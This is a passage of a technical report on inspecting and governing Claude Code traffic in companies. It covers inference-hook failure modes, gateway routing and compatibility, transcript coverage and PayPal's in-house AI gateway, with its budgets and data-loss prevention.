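Every inline check needs a rule for what happens when the inspector doesn't respond. Anthropic lets administrators choose between "Allow the request", which fails open, and "Block the request", which fails closed. The setting is "Allow the request" when an administrator first saves the configuration.

Levi calls this the most important security decision in the feature. Failing closed makes the customer's server a single point of failure for every Claude user in the company, while failing open means that inspection isn't guaranteed. Nammour expects most companies to choose fail open after their first outage. That is plausible, but she offers no data. MintMCP, which sells a service that answers the hooks, advises customers to fail closed so that no prompt goes through uninspected.

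#### The circuit breaker

If the customer's server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and applies the chosen rule to every request the server would have inspected. Anthropic calls this the circuit breaker. All inspection stops if the rule is "Allow the request", while "Block the request" cuts off access to Claude for everyone whose requests are subject to inspection.

Ten minutes after the breaker trips, Anthropic starts sending the server a test request about once a minute, and inspection resumes when the server returns a valid verdict. An administrator can end the interruption sooner by fixing the server and turning enforcement back on. But if anyone changes a hook setting in the meantime, the automatic tests stop and an administrator has to reset the breaker. This could easily happen during an outage, when people tend to try different settings.

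In September, Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks* described the tests as using a real request from the organisation's traffic, which went ahead whatever the server answered. A company that had chosen to fail closed could therefore have let through about one unchecked request a minute while its server was down. By November, Anthropic was using an artificial request with no user content.

#### A server with a 1 MB limit

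A company can also fail open without an outage. Many companies put nginx, a widely used web server, in front of their own software, and nginx by default rejects any request body larger than 1 MB. Anthropic warns about this default, which could affect a long coding session.

1. The conversation has reached 0.9 MB. The server accepts it, scans it and allows it.
2. The agent reads a 200 kB file. The next request for a verdict is about 1.1 MB.
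3. nginx rejects it with status 413, "content too large", before the scanning software receives anything.
4. Anthropic counts this as a failure. It doesn't try again, because the server did respond.
5. Under "Allow the request", the file goes to the model unchecked.
6. Every later request contains the same conversation and is also too large, so the prompt check stays off until something shortens the conversation.

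1 MB is about 250,000 tokens, the units in which models read text, by the common rule of thumb of four characters per token. Only models with very long context windows accept that much, but Anthropic introduced a million-token window with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February. Other default limits are much lower, such as the 100 kB limit in Express, a popular JavaScript web server framework. That is about 25,000 tokens, which a coding agent could reach after reading a few large files.

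Tool-call events would probably still reach the server, because they contain only the latest message. The server could then stop a dangerous command in a session whose files it can no longer check. But rejections for size also count towards the circuit breaker, so a few long sessions might switch off inspection for the whole company. Anthropic doesn't publish how many failures that takes.

The fix is to raise the limit to 64 MiB and test it with a large request. Administrators can spot the problem in the list of recent errors, which by November showed the status code and the size of the rejected request. Under "Allow the request", Anthropic records each unchecked request in the customer's activity feed, except while the breaker is tripped. Nammour advises alerting on those records, and a company that fails open should do so, because developers won't notice that requests are going unchecked.

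#### Choosing between them

Failing open is more dangerous when a user can cause the failure. With the 1 MB limit, a developer can avoid inspection by pasting in a long document. A file that takes the scanner too long to read has the same effect. Nammour describes a hypothetical scanner that needs 400 milliseconds for a short prompt but eleven seconds for a 40-page contract. That exceeds the maximum timeout, so the scanner would never return a verdict on the contract. Failing closed blocks these requests instead, which the developer will at least report.

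Although there is only one failure setting, Anthropic applies it only to requests that it would otherwise inspect. A company could therefore limit inspection to the roles of teams that handle customer data and choose to fail closed. An outage would then stop those teams' work with Claude without affecting anyone else's, but everyone else would have no server-side check.

### What the hooks leave out

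The server can't change a request, so if one line of a long file contains a customer's address, it has to block the whole request or let the address through. The hooks work well alongside a client hook that masks such lines on the laptop, because the server can catch the original text if the masking fails.

The hooks don't check the model's text answers either. The server receives earlier answers with the next prompt event, which is too late to stop them. This gap matters less for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because the agent changes files and runs commands through tool calls, which the newer event covers. Its text answers go to the developer, who is usually entitled to see the files anyway.

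Images are a larger gap. The server receives a placeholder instead of the picture, so a screenshot of a customer database goes to the model with its content unchecked.

The hooks cover only Claude Enterprise. They don't apply to the Claude Platform, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, nor to a developer's personal account or another vendor's agent. Levi writes that there is "no route around it from the client side", but he means for governed requests. If a developer switches Claude Code to a separate API key, the hooks no longer inspect its requests.

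If a company uses hooks along with a gateway that calls the model with a Claude Platform key or through Bedrock, the hooks don't cover the gateway's requests, so the gateway has to check them itself.

Some of Anthropic's own services are also exempt. Its Code Review feature, which reviews changes proposed on GitHub, and its hosted security scans send repository code to the model without calling the customer's server. The hooks do apply when a developer runs a review locally in Claude Code.

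### The August criticism

Twelve days after the launch, Nammour called the hooks "half a solution". She was writing for Teleskope, which sells software that classifies and redacts sensitive data, so her criticism that the hooks lack redaction also promotes her company's product. Most of her factual points matched Levi's review, published the day before, and Anthropic has since addressed some of them.

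| Criticism in August | Position in November |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in the model's reply gets a check | Anthropic can check tool calls before they run, but still not text answers |
| After the circuit breaker trips, inspection stays off until an administrator acts | Recovery is automatic unless someone changes a setting; this was already so by 6 September |
| Voice mode bypasses the hooks | Covered, except for a small share of tool calls |
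| The server can only allow or deny | Unchanged |
| Images go unchecked | Unchanged |
| The default is to fail open | Unchanged |
| No Claude Platform, Bedrock or Google Cloud traffic | Unchanged |

The first change matters most for coding agents. Nammour based her argument on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. She said the hooks addressed the first two conditions but not the third. That was a fair description in August, when an upload command reached the server only after it had run. A coding agent sends information out mainly through tool calls, so the newer event also covers much of the third condition.

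A customer record fetched through a tool call has to pass the prompt check before the model reads it, as she explains elsewhere in the same article. Her claim that a company can't stop the model from reading such a record and repeating it to the user was therefore too strong even then. The model can do this only if the server allows the record in.

Her warning about blunt denials is more convincing. She argues that people moved to personal email and unmanaged accounts when older DLP products blocked them outright, and that engineers who meet several false alarms in a week will stop using the approved version of Claude Code. She cites no measurements, but developers have an obvious incentive to avoid the approved version, particularly since a denial can force them to rewind part of a session. Source code is likely to cause false alarms because it often contains invented names and card numbers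 for testing. A company would do well to start with categories its scanner recognises reliably, such as live credentials.

Levi's remaining objection is that the server receives the conversation but not the state of the laptop, such as which folders and credentials the agent can reach. The labels on tool calls help a little, but Anthropic notes that they identify who runs or provides a tool, not what it can reach.

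### The hooks in the example session

Suppose the company in the earlier example has turned on inference hooks with tool-call validation, and its server scans for personal data. The developer's instruction contains nothing sensitive, so the server allows it. When the model issues a tool call to read the sample file, the server receives the file's path, which looks like any other test file's, and allows the call too.

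Claude Code then reads the file and sends its text to Anthropic. The next prompt event contains the customers' names and addresses, and the scanner finds them. The server denies the request, so the model never processes the records. But Anthropic has received them, and so has the security supplier if the company doesn't run the server itself. The developer has to rewind the session and replace the export with invented data, because otherwise the agent would read the file again and the server would deny that request too.

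If the scanner misses the records, the server can still block the upload when the model returns the command for it. The server can deny the command because the website isn't on the company's list of approved destinations, without assessing the file's contents. This was impossible in the first weeks after the launch because the hooks had no tool-call event.

The second check works only if the command shows where the data is going. If the repository already contained a script that uploads files for checking, the model's command might be just `./validate.sh`. Unless the agent had read the script earlier in the session, the server would receive only its name, with no information about what it does. To stop the upload, the company would need the sandbox's list of permitted domains or a filter on its own network.

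## Routing Claude Code through a gateway

A gateway lets a company inspect Claude Code's model traffic on a server it controls. Using a gateway can also change who pays for the tokens and prevent Anthropic's transcripts and inference hooks from covering the sessions. The details below date from November 2026 unless noted.

### Putting the gateway in the path

Claude Code normally sends inference requests to `api.anthropic.com`, but setting the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sends them to another address. Anthropic's *Roll out an LLM gateway for your organization* describes the rollout roughly as follows.

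1. The company deploys the gateway at an HTTPS address and gives it a provider credential, such as an API key from the Claude Console or a credential for Amazon Bedrock.
2. The gateway issues a separate key to each developer.
3. An administrator sends a short test request for every model name that developers can select, because a name the gateway doesn't route returns error 404.
4. The administrator puts the gateway's address in the managed settings file, along with an `apiKeyHelper`, a command that fetches the developer's own key from the company's secrets store.
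5. On a developer's machine, the administrator runs `/status` to check the address and sends a test request to check that the reply arrives in pieces.

From then on, Claude Code sends each request to the gateway with the developer's key. The gateway checks the key, applies the company's rules and forwards the request with the provider credential. That credential never reaches a laptop, so when a developer leaves, the company only has to revoke that person's key.

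The managed address overrides any address a developer sets in the shell. However, Claude Code reaches Bedrock and other cloud providers through different variables, so the address alone may not keep all traffic on the gateway. To close this gap, the administrator can set `allowedProviders` to `["customEndpoint"]` in the same file as the address. Claude Code then refuses any session pointed elsewhere, including at Anthropic directly. This setting requires version 2.1.285 or later. It also blocks Cowork on the laptop when the desktop app uses a claude.ai login, because Claude Code treats those sessions as going to Anthropic.

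Like other managed settings, this lock doesn't affect other programs, so the company may also want to block the provider's address on its network.

Anthropic warns that if a managed setting requires developers to log in to their company's Claude organisation, it blocks gateway credentials. An administrator who adds a gateway without removing that setting will lock every developer out at startup.

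Some versions of Claude Code need separate configuration. The desktop app ignores `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` and reads the gateway's address from its own file. Automated jobs need the address and a key in their own environment. Claude Code in Slack and in Anthropic's cloud can't use the gateway, and Anthropic advises companies not to enable them for users whose traffic must go through it. Administrators have to turn off cloud sessions in the admin console because no managed setting does this.

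### What the gateway has to forward

A gateway that only passed text back and forth would break Claude Code fairly soon. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* explains that Claude Code lists many newer capabilities in the `anthropic-beta` request header and often adds a matching field to the request body. If the gateway removes the header but passes the field, the provider rejects the request with error 400. If it removes both, the feature turns off without an error.

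These headers and fields change with each release, so Anthropic tells operators to forward unfamiliar ones instead of allowing only those on an approved list. Security teams usually prefer to approve each field first, but a fixed list will break the next feature that needs a new header or field.

The table gives some of the failures that Anthropic documents.

| What the gateway does | Effect on Claude Code |
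| --- | --- |
| Removes a beta header but passes its field | Error 400, usually naming the field |
| Removes the header for extended context | The feature is missing, with no error |
| Removes the markers for prompt caching | No error, but the provider charges the full input rate for the whole conversation on every turn |
| Holds a reply until it is complete | The session stalls |
| Removes the keep-alive signals | Claude Code may abandon a reply while the model is thinking |
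| Rewrites the provider's error messages | Automatic recovery fails, because it depends on their wording |
| Applies ordinary web firewall rules to request bodies | Error 403 on real sessions, while short tests succeed |

The caching failure could be expensive because the agent resends so much text. A company might not notice until the bill arrives, so it should check the cache figures returned with each reply during the first test.

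A web application firewall can flag source code because code often resembles the text of an attack on a website, and this failure is easy to miss. Anthropic advises exempting the gateway's path from these attack-detection rules. The exemption needn't affect a data loss prevention scan, which looks for different things.

#### Masking text

Many buyers want a gateway that replaces customers' names with placeholders and lets the rest of a request through, but Anthropic advises operators to "inspect without modifying". Rewriting the body can separate a field from its header. It can also trigger a check in which Anthropic compares the earlier conversation with what the model received when it produced its reasoning, and rejects the request if the two differ. Claude Code then removes the earlier reasoning and retries, so the session continues but the model loses some of its previous work.

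Masking may still work if the gateway replaces a given name with the same placeholder every time, because Anthropic would then receive a consistent conversation and the check should pass. The check would fail if the gateway generated new placeholders for each request. In the example session from the first section, masking could let the agent keep working on the bug in the import program after reading the real customer export. But the company would have to test this with each release, and refusing the request is simpler and more reliable.

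#### Stopping a tool call in a reply

The gateway has to check the model's reply to catch the upload command in the example. It can't evaluate the command until all of it has arrived, but Claude Code is designed to receive the reply in pieces. The gateway could hold back only the part that contains the tool call and send keep-alive signals in the meantime. If it blocks the command, it shouldn't just cut off the reply, because Claude Code treats an incomplete reply as a dropped connection and may resend the request.

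#### Keeping up with releases

Anthropic recommends testing each new version of Claude Code against the gateway before developers receive it, and an administrator can set a maximum version to allow time for this. Some changes produce no error. For example, upgrading can change which model a short name such as `opus` refers to. If the gateway uses its own name for a model, such as `prod-opus`, Claude Code may not recognise it, in which case it will assume a context window of a million tokens, whatever the real limit is.

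Rate limits also need to allow for retries. Claude Code retries temporary failures, including rate-limit refusals, up to 10 times, so one request can reach the gateway 11 times.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this work, since it offers a gateway that it says avoids the work. But the failures are specific enough for a buyer to reproduce, and Anthropic has made some of them less serious. From version 2.1.304, for instance, Claude Code retries without the context-management field if that field is rejected. A company with old clients and an old gateway will probably have the most trouble.

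### Features lost and traffic left outside

Using a gateway disables some Claude Code features, even if the gateway forwards everything correctly. Voice dictation doesn't work with a gateway credential because it requires a claude.ai login. Remote Control, which links a running session to the developer's claude.ai account, stops working even if the only change is the address Claude Code sends requests to. Gateway sessions also aren't eligible for Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, which is meant for customers subject to the US health privacy law, so a healthcare company that adds a gateway to protect patient data would lose the protection of that configuration.

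Claude Code labels the requests it sends to the gateway with a session identifier. Requests for work delegated to a subagent (a second agent started within the session) also carry an identifier for that agent. From version 2.1.273, an administrator can have Claude Code report the names of the tools that just ran and how long each took, which could help an operator find unusual sessions without storing their text.

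According to Anthropic, an administrator can turn off most of the background traffic that bypasses the gateway, such as version checks, telemetry and release notes, by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` to 1. This also stops automatic updates, so the administrator needs another way to distribute new versions.

Claude Code still checks with Anthropic that a domain is safe before its WebFetch tool opens a web page. A company that blocks direct access to Anthropic must either turn this check off with its separate setting or allow it through the firewall. Fast mode can also appear unavailable behind such a firewall, even though model requests work through the gateway, because its availability check goes directly to Anthropic.

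Commands also run locally, outside the gateway, so if the gateway lets the upload command in the example through, the laptop runs it without a second gateway check.

### Who pays

When Claude Code uses a gateway credential, the provider charges per-token API rates to the account that owns the credential the gateway forwards. That may be the company's Console account or its account with a cloud provider. The developer's claude.ai login stays on the machine, but Claude Code doesn't use it, and the subscription's usage limits no longer apply. A company that already has Claude subscriptions would pay for this usage separately.

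According to Anthropic, if the administrator changes only the address and issues no gateway credential, requests still go through the gateway, but the developer's claude.ai login stays active and usage counts against the subscription. The gateway must then forward the login token and a related value in the `anthropic-beta` header, or requests fail with a 401 error.

Changing only the address is cheaper for a company with subscriptions, but it weakens the gateway's control. The developer's login also works without the gateway, so that control depends on the settings that keep Claude Code pointed at the gateway. The gateway also receives a live login token for every developer, so a break-in would do more damage.

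### What happens to Anthropic's own records

The earlier section on audit records left unclear whether the Compliance API includes the agent's work with local files. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* largely confirms that it does, since its sample transcript contains a call to read a local test file, followed by the file's text. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, but a customer can request up to about 1 MiB. Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years unless the customer has set another period or a special arrangement applies.

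Using a gateway can unintentionally stop transcript capture. Anthropic captures transcripts on its servers as requests arrive, but only when the developer uses a Claude Enterprise login. A gateway normally forwards requests with a Console key or a cloud provider's credential, and transcripts don't include requests made with either.

Inference hooks, which Anthropic also limits to Claude Enterprise, follow much the same boundary.

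Anthropic's documentation does not directly cover the case where only the address changes. Since the request still reaches Anthropic with the developer's Enterprise login, the transcripts and hooks should keep working. The table shows the likely result for each arrangement, assuming the company has turned on both features.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Transcripts | Inference hooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
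| Direct connection with an Enterprise login | The company, under its Claude plan | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway that forwards the Enterprise login | The company, under its Claude plan | Probably | Probably |
| Gateway that forwards a Console key | The company, at API rates | No | No |
| Gateway that forwards to Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry | The company, through its cloud account | No | No |
| Claude apps gateway | The owner of the gateway's provider credential | No | No |

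Billing and transcript access depend on the credential that reaches Anthropic, which may differ from the one on the developer's laptop. For example, a gateway might replace a developer's Enterprise login with a Console key before forwarding the request. Claude Code would still show the Enterprise login, but the company would pay API rates and receive no transcript.

A company can test this by sending an unusual phrase through the gateway and looking for it in the Compliance API after a few minutes. It can test the hooks by having its server deny the same phrase. Even if the tests pass, Anthropic's transcript contains only what the gateway forwarded, so requests it blocked won't appear and text it masked will appear masked.

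Where the tests fail, the company has to keep its own transcripts at the gateway or export the content through OpenTelemetry, which runs on the laptop. It should arrange this before switching developers over, because Anthropic can't later supply conversations it never captured.

### The Claude apps gateway

Anthropic released its own gateway on 29 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026), companies previously had to give each developer a cloud credential, push settings to every laptop and build separate tools to track spending. The gateway is part of the `claude` program that developers install. A company runs it in a container on Linux, with a PostgreSQL database.

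AWS followed with a version for its own customers. InfoQ's *AWS Ships Claude Apps Gateway as Self-Hosted Control Plane for Claude Code* (2026) reported in July that the AWS version manages Claude Code and Claude Desktop and sends requests to Bedrock or the Claude Platform on AWS.

Developers sign in through a browser with their work account. The gateway gives them a token that lasts one hour by default and renews it until the company disables the account. It also selects a policy for the developer's group and passes it to Claude Code. It can limit spending by day, week or month for the whole organisation, a group or one person.

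The gateway rejects requests for models a group may not use, while Claude Code applies the other managed settings on the laptop, according to Anthropic's documentation. The launch post's claim that the gateway enforces policy "on every request" is therefore only partly right. The gateway also can't verify that a request comes from Claude Code, since a token identifies the developer and not the program. A developer who used a valid token in another program would still face the limits on models and spending, but not the rules about commands and files.

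If a signed-in Claude Code session can't reach the gateway at startup, it exits after about 10 seconds instead of running without its policy. Claude Code also won't sign in to a gateway at a public address unless the address is in a block that the company owns and has declared internal. Anthropic's reason is that a trusted gateway can push settings that run commands on developers' machines.

This gateway is of limited use for data loss prevention because none of the functions listed in its launch post (identity, policy, telemetry, routing and spending caps) scans the text of a request. The gateway also doesn't store prompts or replies. Because its sign-in replaces the Enterprise login, the company also loses inference hooks and Compliance API transcripts.

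In the example session, the gateway would therefore forward the customer export like any other file. A company could use the gateway to deliver a client hook that scans files on the laptop, and could collect detailed logs through its telemetry, but the company would have to supply the scanner and decide where to keep the logs. The product suits a company that has to run Claude through its own cloud account, for example to keep data in a particular region. A company mainly concerned with content inspection would get more from Claude Enterprise with inference hooks or from a gateway that scans requests.

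#### Automated pipelines and other limits

A person must approve every sign-in to the gateway in a browser, so an automated job that tests or reviews code can't authenticate by itself. Anthropic tells customers to connect those jobs directly to the provider, so they run without the gateway's spending caps or policies, even though often nobody is watching them. A script does use the gateway when it runs on a machine where a developer has already signed in. A developer can also approve a remote machine's sign-in from a laptop.

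Claude Desktop needs its own configuration and a separate sign-in. On a machine with managed settings, the administrator must also set `parentSettingsBehavior` to `"merge"`. Otherwise the gateway's list of permitted network destinations doesn't reach the Claude Code sessions that Desktop starts, and no warning appears.

In July, Anthropic listed further limits. Web search was off because Claude Code couldn't detect whether the provider behind the gateway supported it. The gateway worked with only one identity service, which had to support OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard. The gateway had no administrator screen, so administrators had to edit a configuration file and redeploy the gateway to change its settings.

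### Third-party gateways

A third-party gateway can provide some features that Anthropic's lacks. TrueFoundry's, for example, applies the customer's rules to the content of requests. Automated jobs can also use a gateway that accepts a fixed key, which an administrator stores in the job's environment.

Billing varies between gateways. Cloudflare, a network services company, lets customers pay for Claude with credits bought from Cloudflare or use their own Anthropic key. Customers can store that key in Cloudflare's gateway or pass it from Claude Code. The second option puts the key back on the laptop, and keeping it off laptops is one of the main reasons for having a gateway.

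The customer also takes on more responsibility. Anthropic warns that it doesn't endorse, maintain or audit these products, so if a new version of Claude Code stops working with one, the customer depends on the seller for a fix. Anthropic included the same warning in October 2025 when it published set-up instructions for LiteLLM, a third-party gateway. That was before Anthropic had its own gateway, so the warning probably wasn't written to steer customers towards it.

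Anthropic also tells companies to keep an existing gateway if it meets their needs. It has published the protocol its own gateway uses so that other developers can implement the same features. If they do, buyers may be able to get central sign-in and policy delivery from a product that also inspects content. For now, a buyer should ask the seller how soon it tests each Claude Code release and whether its masking keeps working throughout a long session.

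## PayPal's gateway for 12,000 developers

A company can avoid depending on someone else's gateway by writing its own, as the payments company PayPal did. Six of its engineers described the gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, October 2026). The paper is an unusually full account of a working inline gateway, including its failure rules, a benchmark and mistakes in earlier versions.

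This account comes entirely from PayPal. Google Cloud's customer story *PayPal* repeats the claim of 99.999% availability, but it isn't independent, because it quotes Srinivasan Manoharan, one of the six engineers, and Google supplies much of the infrastructure. In it, Manoharan cites more than 500 models and nearly a billion requests a day, while the paper reports more than 100 models and "millions" of requests. The larger figures probably include PayPal's other machine-learning models, so they don't confirm the smaller ones.

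### Why PayPal built its own

The engineers did not want every application to connect to every model vendor separately. That would spread vendors' keys through the company, make each application depend on one vendor's request format, and prevent anyone from setting a budget covering all of them.

They first tried an off-the-shelf proxy, which they don't name. Its basic routing worked, but it didn't meet PayPal's requirements in four areas:

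- real-time traffic, which PayPal needs for customers' voice calls
- access decisions based on who is making the request
- enforceable budgets for users and organisations
- signing in to cloud providers with the identity of the running service instead of a stored key

The first of these hardly matters for coding agents. The engineers also don't date their evaluation, and other products may have since filled some of the gaps. Anthropic's gateway, for example, now has spending caps. Zuplo's *AI Gateway*, a product page from November 2026, advertises budgets for an organisation, pools within it and single applications. These are sellers' claims, but a company that only wants to govern coding agents might not reach PayPal's verdict today.

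Building a gateway is also a large project. PayPal's has roughly 45,000 lines of Go and 7,000 lines of Rust, plus about 35,000 lines of tests.

### Slow checks outside, streaming work inside

PayPal built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy server, and divided the work according to how long it takes.

A separate program, the control service, makes the decisions that require lookups. It identifies the caller, applies the access rules, checks the budget and gets the provider's credential. These lookups are relatively slow, but they happen once per request, before it leaves PayPal.

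A small filter inside Envoy translates between vendors' formats and counts tokens. It needs no lookups, but it has to process every piece of a streamed reply, and there can be thousands. The engineers didn't want each piece to wait for a call to another program. Agent Router, the open-source project they consider closest to theirs, does both jobs in an outside process.

By default, the control service never reads the reply. Envoy calls the service again only at the end, when the token counts are ready. A third program receives a copy of the traffic for measurements, without delaying the reply or storing the text.

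For coding agents, this means that much of the speed comes from not applying policy to replies. In the example session from the first section, the model's command to upload the customer file would pass through PayPal's gateway to the laptop without a policy check. The filter does report which tools the model called, but only at the end of the reply. PayPal uses this information to advise people which unused tools to remove from their requests. A company that wanted to stop commands at the gateway would have to add a check on replies. (PayPal has a separate gateway for tool servers, which according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) covers more than 100 internal MCP servers.)

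### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer's agent sends a request in Anthropic's format for a Claude model that PayPal reaches through Google's cloud.

1. The agent sends the request with the developer's personal access token, an internal credential tied to their PayPal identity.
2. Envoy holds the request until all of it has arrived, up to a size limit, and passes it to the control service. The control service needs the body because it contains the name of the model.
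3. The control service identifies the developer, looks up the model and checks whether this person may use it. If not, the developer gets the same 404 error as for a model that doesn't exist, so the error doesn't reveal models in limited release.
4. The control service obtains a credential for the provider and checks the developer's rate limits and budget. If the use case requires data loss prevention, the gateway also inspects the content before sending it.
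5. The filter converts the request to the format Google's platform expects. It leaves the conversation as it is and changes only the surrounding fields, apart from adding markers for prompt caching.
6. As the reply streams back, the filter converts each piece to the agent's format and counts the tokens.
7. When the reply ends, the control service calculates its cost and adds it to the developer's spending.
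8. Envoy writes a usage record to its access log, which other software copies to PayPal's data warehouse.

Step 5 is harder when the agent and the model come from different vendors. For example, Google's Gemini models attach a signature to each tool call and require it back on the next turn, but some agents drop fields they don't recognise. PayPal's filter stores the signature in the tool call's identifier, which agents have to return unchanged. The filter also counts request fields it can't classify, so the engineers notice when a vendor adds a field. A company that routes Claude Code only to Claude models can avoid most of this translation, though it still has to forward new headers and fields.

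#### When part of the gateway fails

The gateway rejects a request if the control service is unavailable, or if it can't evaluate an access rule or complete a data loss prevention check. PayPal's data checks thus fail closed, whereas Anthropic's inference hooks fail open unless an administrator changes the setting. If PayPal's measurement program fails, traffic continues.

This choice makes reliability more important, because an outage of the control service would stop developers' agents and many of PayPal's other AI products at once. Availability of 99.999% would mean about five minutes of downtime a year, but PayPal uses its own measure of availability and doesn't give the period it covers.

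#### What the gateway records

An earlier version of the gateway queued usage records in memory. It silently lost records when the queue was full, the service shut down, or a client disconnected mid-reply. Such disconnections would be common with coding agents, since developers often interrupt them. PayPal moved the records to Envoy's access log, which includes even interrupted and rejected requests.

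The move would have left many columns in the warehouse empty, because Envoy silently discards information from an outside program unless the configuration lists it as permitted. The problem showed up only in a test against a real copy of Envoy.

Each record contains the caller, model, token counts, cost and outcome, but not the text of the conversation. Anthropic's transcripts also leave out Claude requests made through Google's cloud. A company copying this design would need to store conversations separately to investigate what an agent had done.

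### Budgets that follow the organisation chart

The gateway keeps a running total of what each person has spent on each model in the current day, week and month. A budget rule adds up the relevant totals and compares them with a limit:

share of budget used = spending on the models covered by the rule in the current period ÷ limit

For example, an administrator might limit each person to $400 a month on Claude's Opus models. A developer who has spent $250 on one Opus version and $170 on another has used $420, or 105% of the budget. The gateway blocks their next Opus request but still accepts requests for models that the rule doesn't cover.

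The rule works the same way if the administrator writes it on the 20th of the month, because the totals already include spending since the 1st. But a new rule can block people as soon as it takes effect, so PayPal starts new rules in shadow mode, without blocking anyone. A typical rule also sends a warning email at 90%.

PayPal's rules name leaders instead of teams. A rule for a leader's organisation applies to everyone below that leader in the reporting chain, so a team that moves to another leader comes under that leader's budget without anyone editing the rule. Business unit administrators can set their own limits, but not above any maximum the central platform team has locked. A higher limit normally needs that team's approval.

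The limits aren't exact, because the control service checks the budget before a request and adds the cost after the reply. A developer running several agents in parallel could start requests just below the limit and end up above it. It is also unclear whether interrupted replies count towards the budget. Sasidharan and colleagues say the access log still records them, but the control service updates its totals only when it receives the token counts at the end.

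### Blocking, redacting or replacing sensitive data

PayPal's data loss prevention layer uses pattern rules to find text with a recognisable form. It also uses a detection model that PayPal trained for the purpose and runs on its own servers. The model uses the surrounding text as well, because the same date or number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Both checks run before the outside provider receives anything, whereas with inference hooks, Anthropic already has the text when the customer's server checks it.

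The policy for each use case determines what happens when a detector finds something.

- **Block.** The gateway refuses the request.
- **Redact.** The gateway masks or removes the sensitive text and sends the rest. This can spoil the task. A model can't apply a rule about age, for instance, if the gateway has masked the date of birth.
- **Replace.** The gateway substitutes a realistic value in the same format, then puts the original back in the reply before the client receives it.

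Replacement would suit the example session well, because the invented names and addresses would have the same form as the customers' own.

However, the engineers recommend replacement for conversational uses and don't discuss coding agents, which raise two further problems.

The first is consistency, because any gateway that masks text needs to use the same substitute for a given value throughout a session. PayPal's gateway keeps the original values only during a request, and the engineers don't report whether it would use the same substitutes when the agent sends the file again.

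The second is that a coding agent's replies contain code and commands. Suppose the model copies one of the invented customers into a new test. If the gateway restores values in tool calls as well as ordinary text, it would put the real customer's name back before the agent saves the file. The developer could then commit personal data to the repository, even though the model never received it. A company using replacement with coding agents should test this case and might leave the substitutes in place when the agent writes files.

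#### How much traffic the layer inspects

PayPal applies this layer only where a use case's data classification requires it. The engineers don't report how much coding traffic it inspects, so it may not scan prompts from all 12,000 developers. They also don't report how often the detectors miss sensitive data or raise false alarms, but they say that accuracy varies with the type of data and that the layer reduces exposure without eliminating it.

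An application adopts the layer through its configuration and a flag on each request. The engineers don't explain what happens when a request arrives without the flag. A gateway meant to control developers should use the caller's identity to decide whether to inspect a request, because a developer could change a flag that the agent sends.

### The benchmark

Sasidharan and colleagues measured how much delay the gateway adds before a request reaches the model. They replaced the model with a stand-in that always responded in 110 milliseconds, and simulated 1,000 or 2,000 users for five minutes at a time. Each gateway instance had four virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory.

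With two instances handling about 2,260 requests a second, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests were delayed by 11 milliseconds or less. No requests failed. Halving the load didn't change these figures, and using four instances changed them by at most a millisecond, so queues probably weren't causing the delay. A single PayPal workload has reached 1,000 requests a second, less than half of the 2,260 tested.

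The engineers disclose several conditions that probably made the result better than it would be in everyday use.

- The test excluded all processing of the reply, including the translation of streamed text.
- All the simulated users shared one credential. The control service had it in memory and didn't have to look it up each time.
- The program generating the requests ran in the same cluster as the gateway, so the network distance was short.
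- The test covered signing in, finding the model, obtaining the provider's credential and rewriting the request. PayPal's figures for live traffic would depend on which other policies apply.

The engineers don't include data loss prevention in their list of steps, and running a detection model over a long conversation could easily take longer than everything else the gateway does. They also don't give the size of the test requests, which matters for coding agents because the gateway waits for the whole request and an agent's requests grow as the session continues.

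The benchmark is therefore good evidence that identity checks and routing can be fast, but it gives no estimate of how much delay content inspection adds to a request or a whole session.

### The gateway in production

PayPal gives these figures for September 2026:

| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Developers using the gateway | More than 12,000 |
| Other use cases in production | Hundreds |
| Requests per day | Millions |
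| Tokens per day | About 200 billion |
| Models | More than 100 |
| Simultaneous voice calls | More than 2,000 |
| Input read from the prompt cache | Up to 96% in the best workloads |

The token figure covers all traffic, including customers' voice calls and other products. Dividing it by the number of developers gives about 17 million tokens each per day, which is not a reliable estimate of how much a developer's agent uses.

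The cache figure comes from coding agents. A high rate lowers the bill, but the engineers don't report what the rate would be without the gateway's caching markers. Claude Code already sets its own markers, so the gateway may have added little for Claude Code sessions.

They also don't name the coding agents that PayPal uses. Cursor quotes Prakhar Mehrotra, PayPal's head of AI, as saying that developers want to work at PayPal because it supports tools like Cursor, but the quote doesn't establish whether Cursor's traffic passes through the gateway.

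PayPal moved to the new system gradually. Its engineers put Envoy in front of the existing service and transferred one function at a time, so no team had to change its application. When they replaced their policy engine, they ran the old and new engines side by side and compared their decisions. Other companies could do the same without writing their own gateway, for example by running a purchased gateway in a mode that only logs what it would block.

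### Which gains need a proxy

PayPal's results show what one central gateway can do, but a company that uses a single vendor may get several of the same benefits from that vendor's console, such as the one in Claude Enterprise.

Anthropic's *Giving admins more visibility and control over Claude spend* describes usage and cost reports for each person and group, and controls over which models each role can use. Administrators get alerts when spending reaches 75% and 90% of the organisation's limit. They can also export the data to the software they use to track other cloud costs.

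The console's budgets are simpler than PayPal's. According to Anthropic's *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans*, an administrator can set a monthly limit for each member of a group and give the group a shared budget, which counts only spending after its creation. Claude ignores nested groups, so the budgets can't follow a reporting chain automatically. A company could get much the same effect by having its identity system maintain one group per leader, containing everyone below that leader. Anthropic allows up to 1,000 groups.

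| Gain | With one vendor's controls | What a gateway can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs by person and team | Yes | One record for all vendors |
| Different models for different roles | Yes | One set of rules for all vendors |
| Budgets by organisation | Mostly, with monthly limits by group | Daily and weekly limits, reporting chains and totals across vendors |
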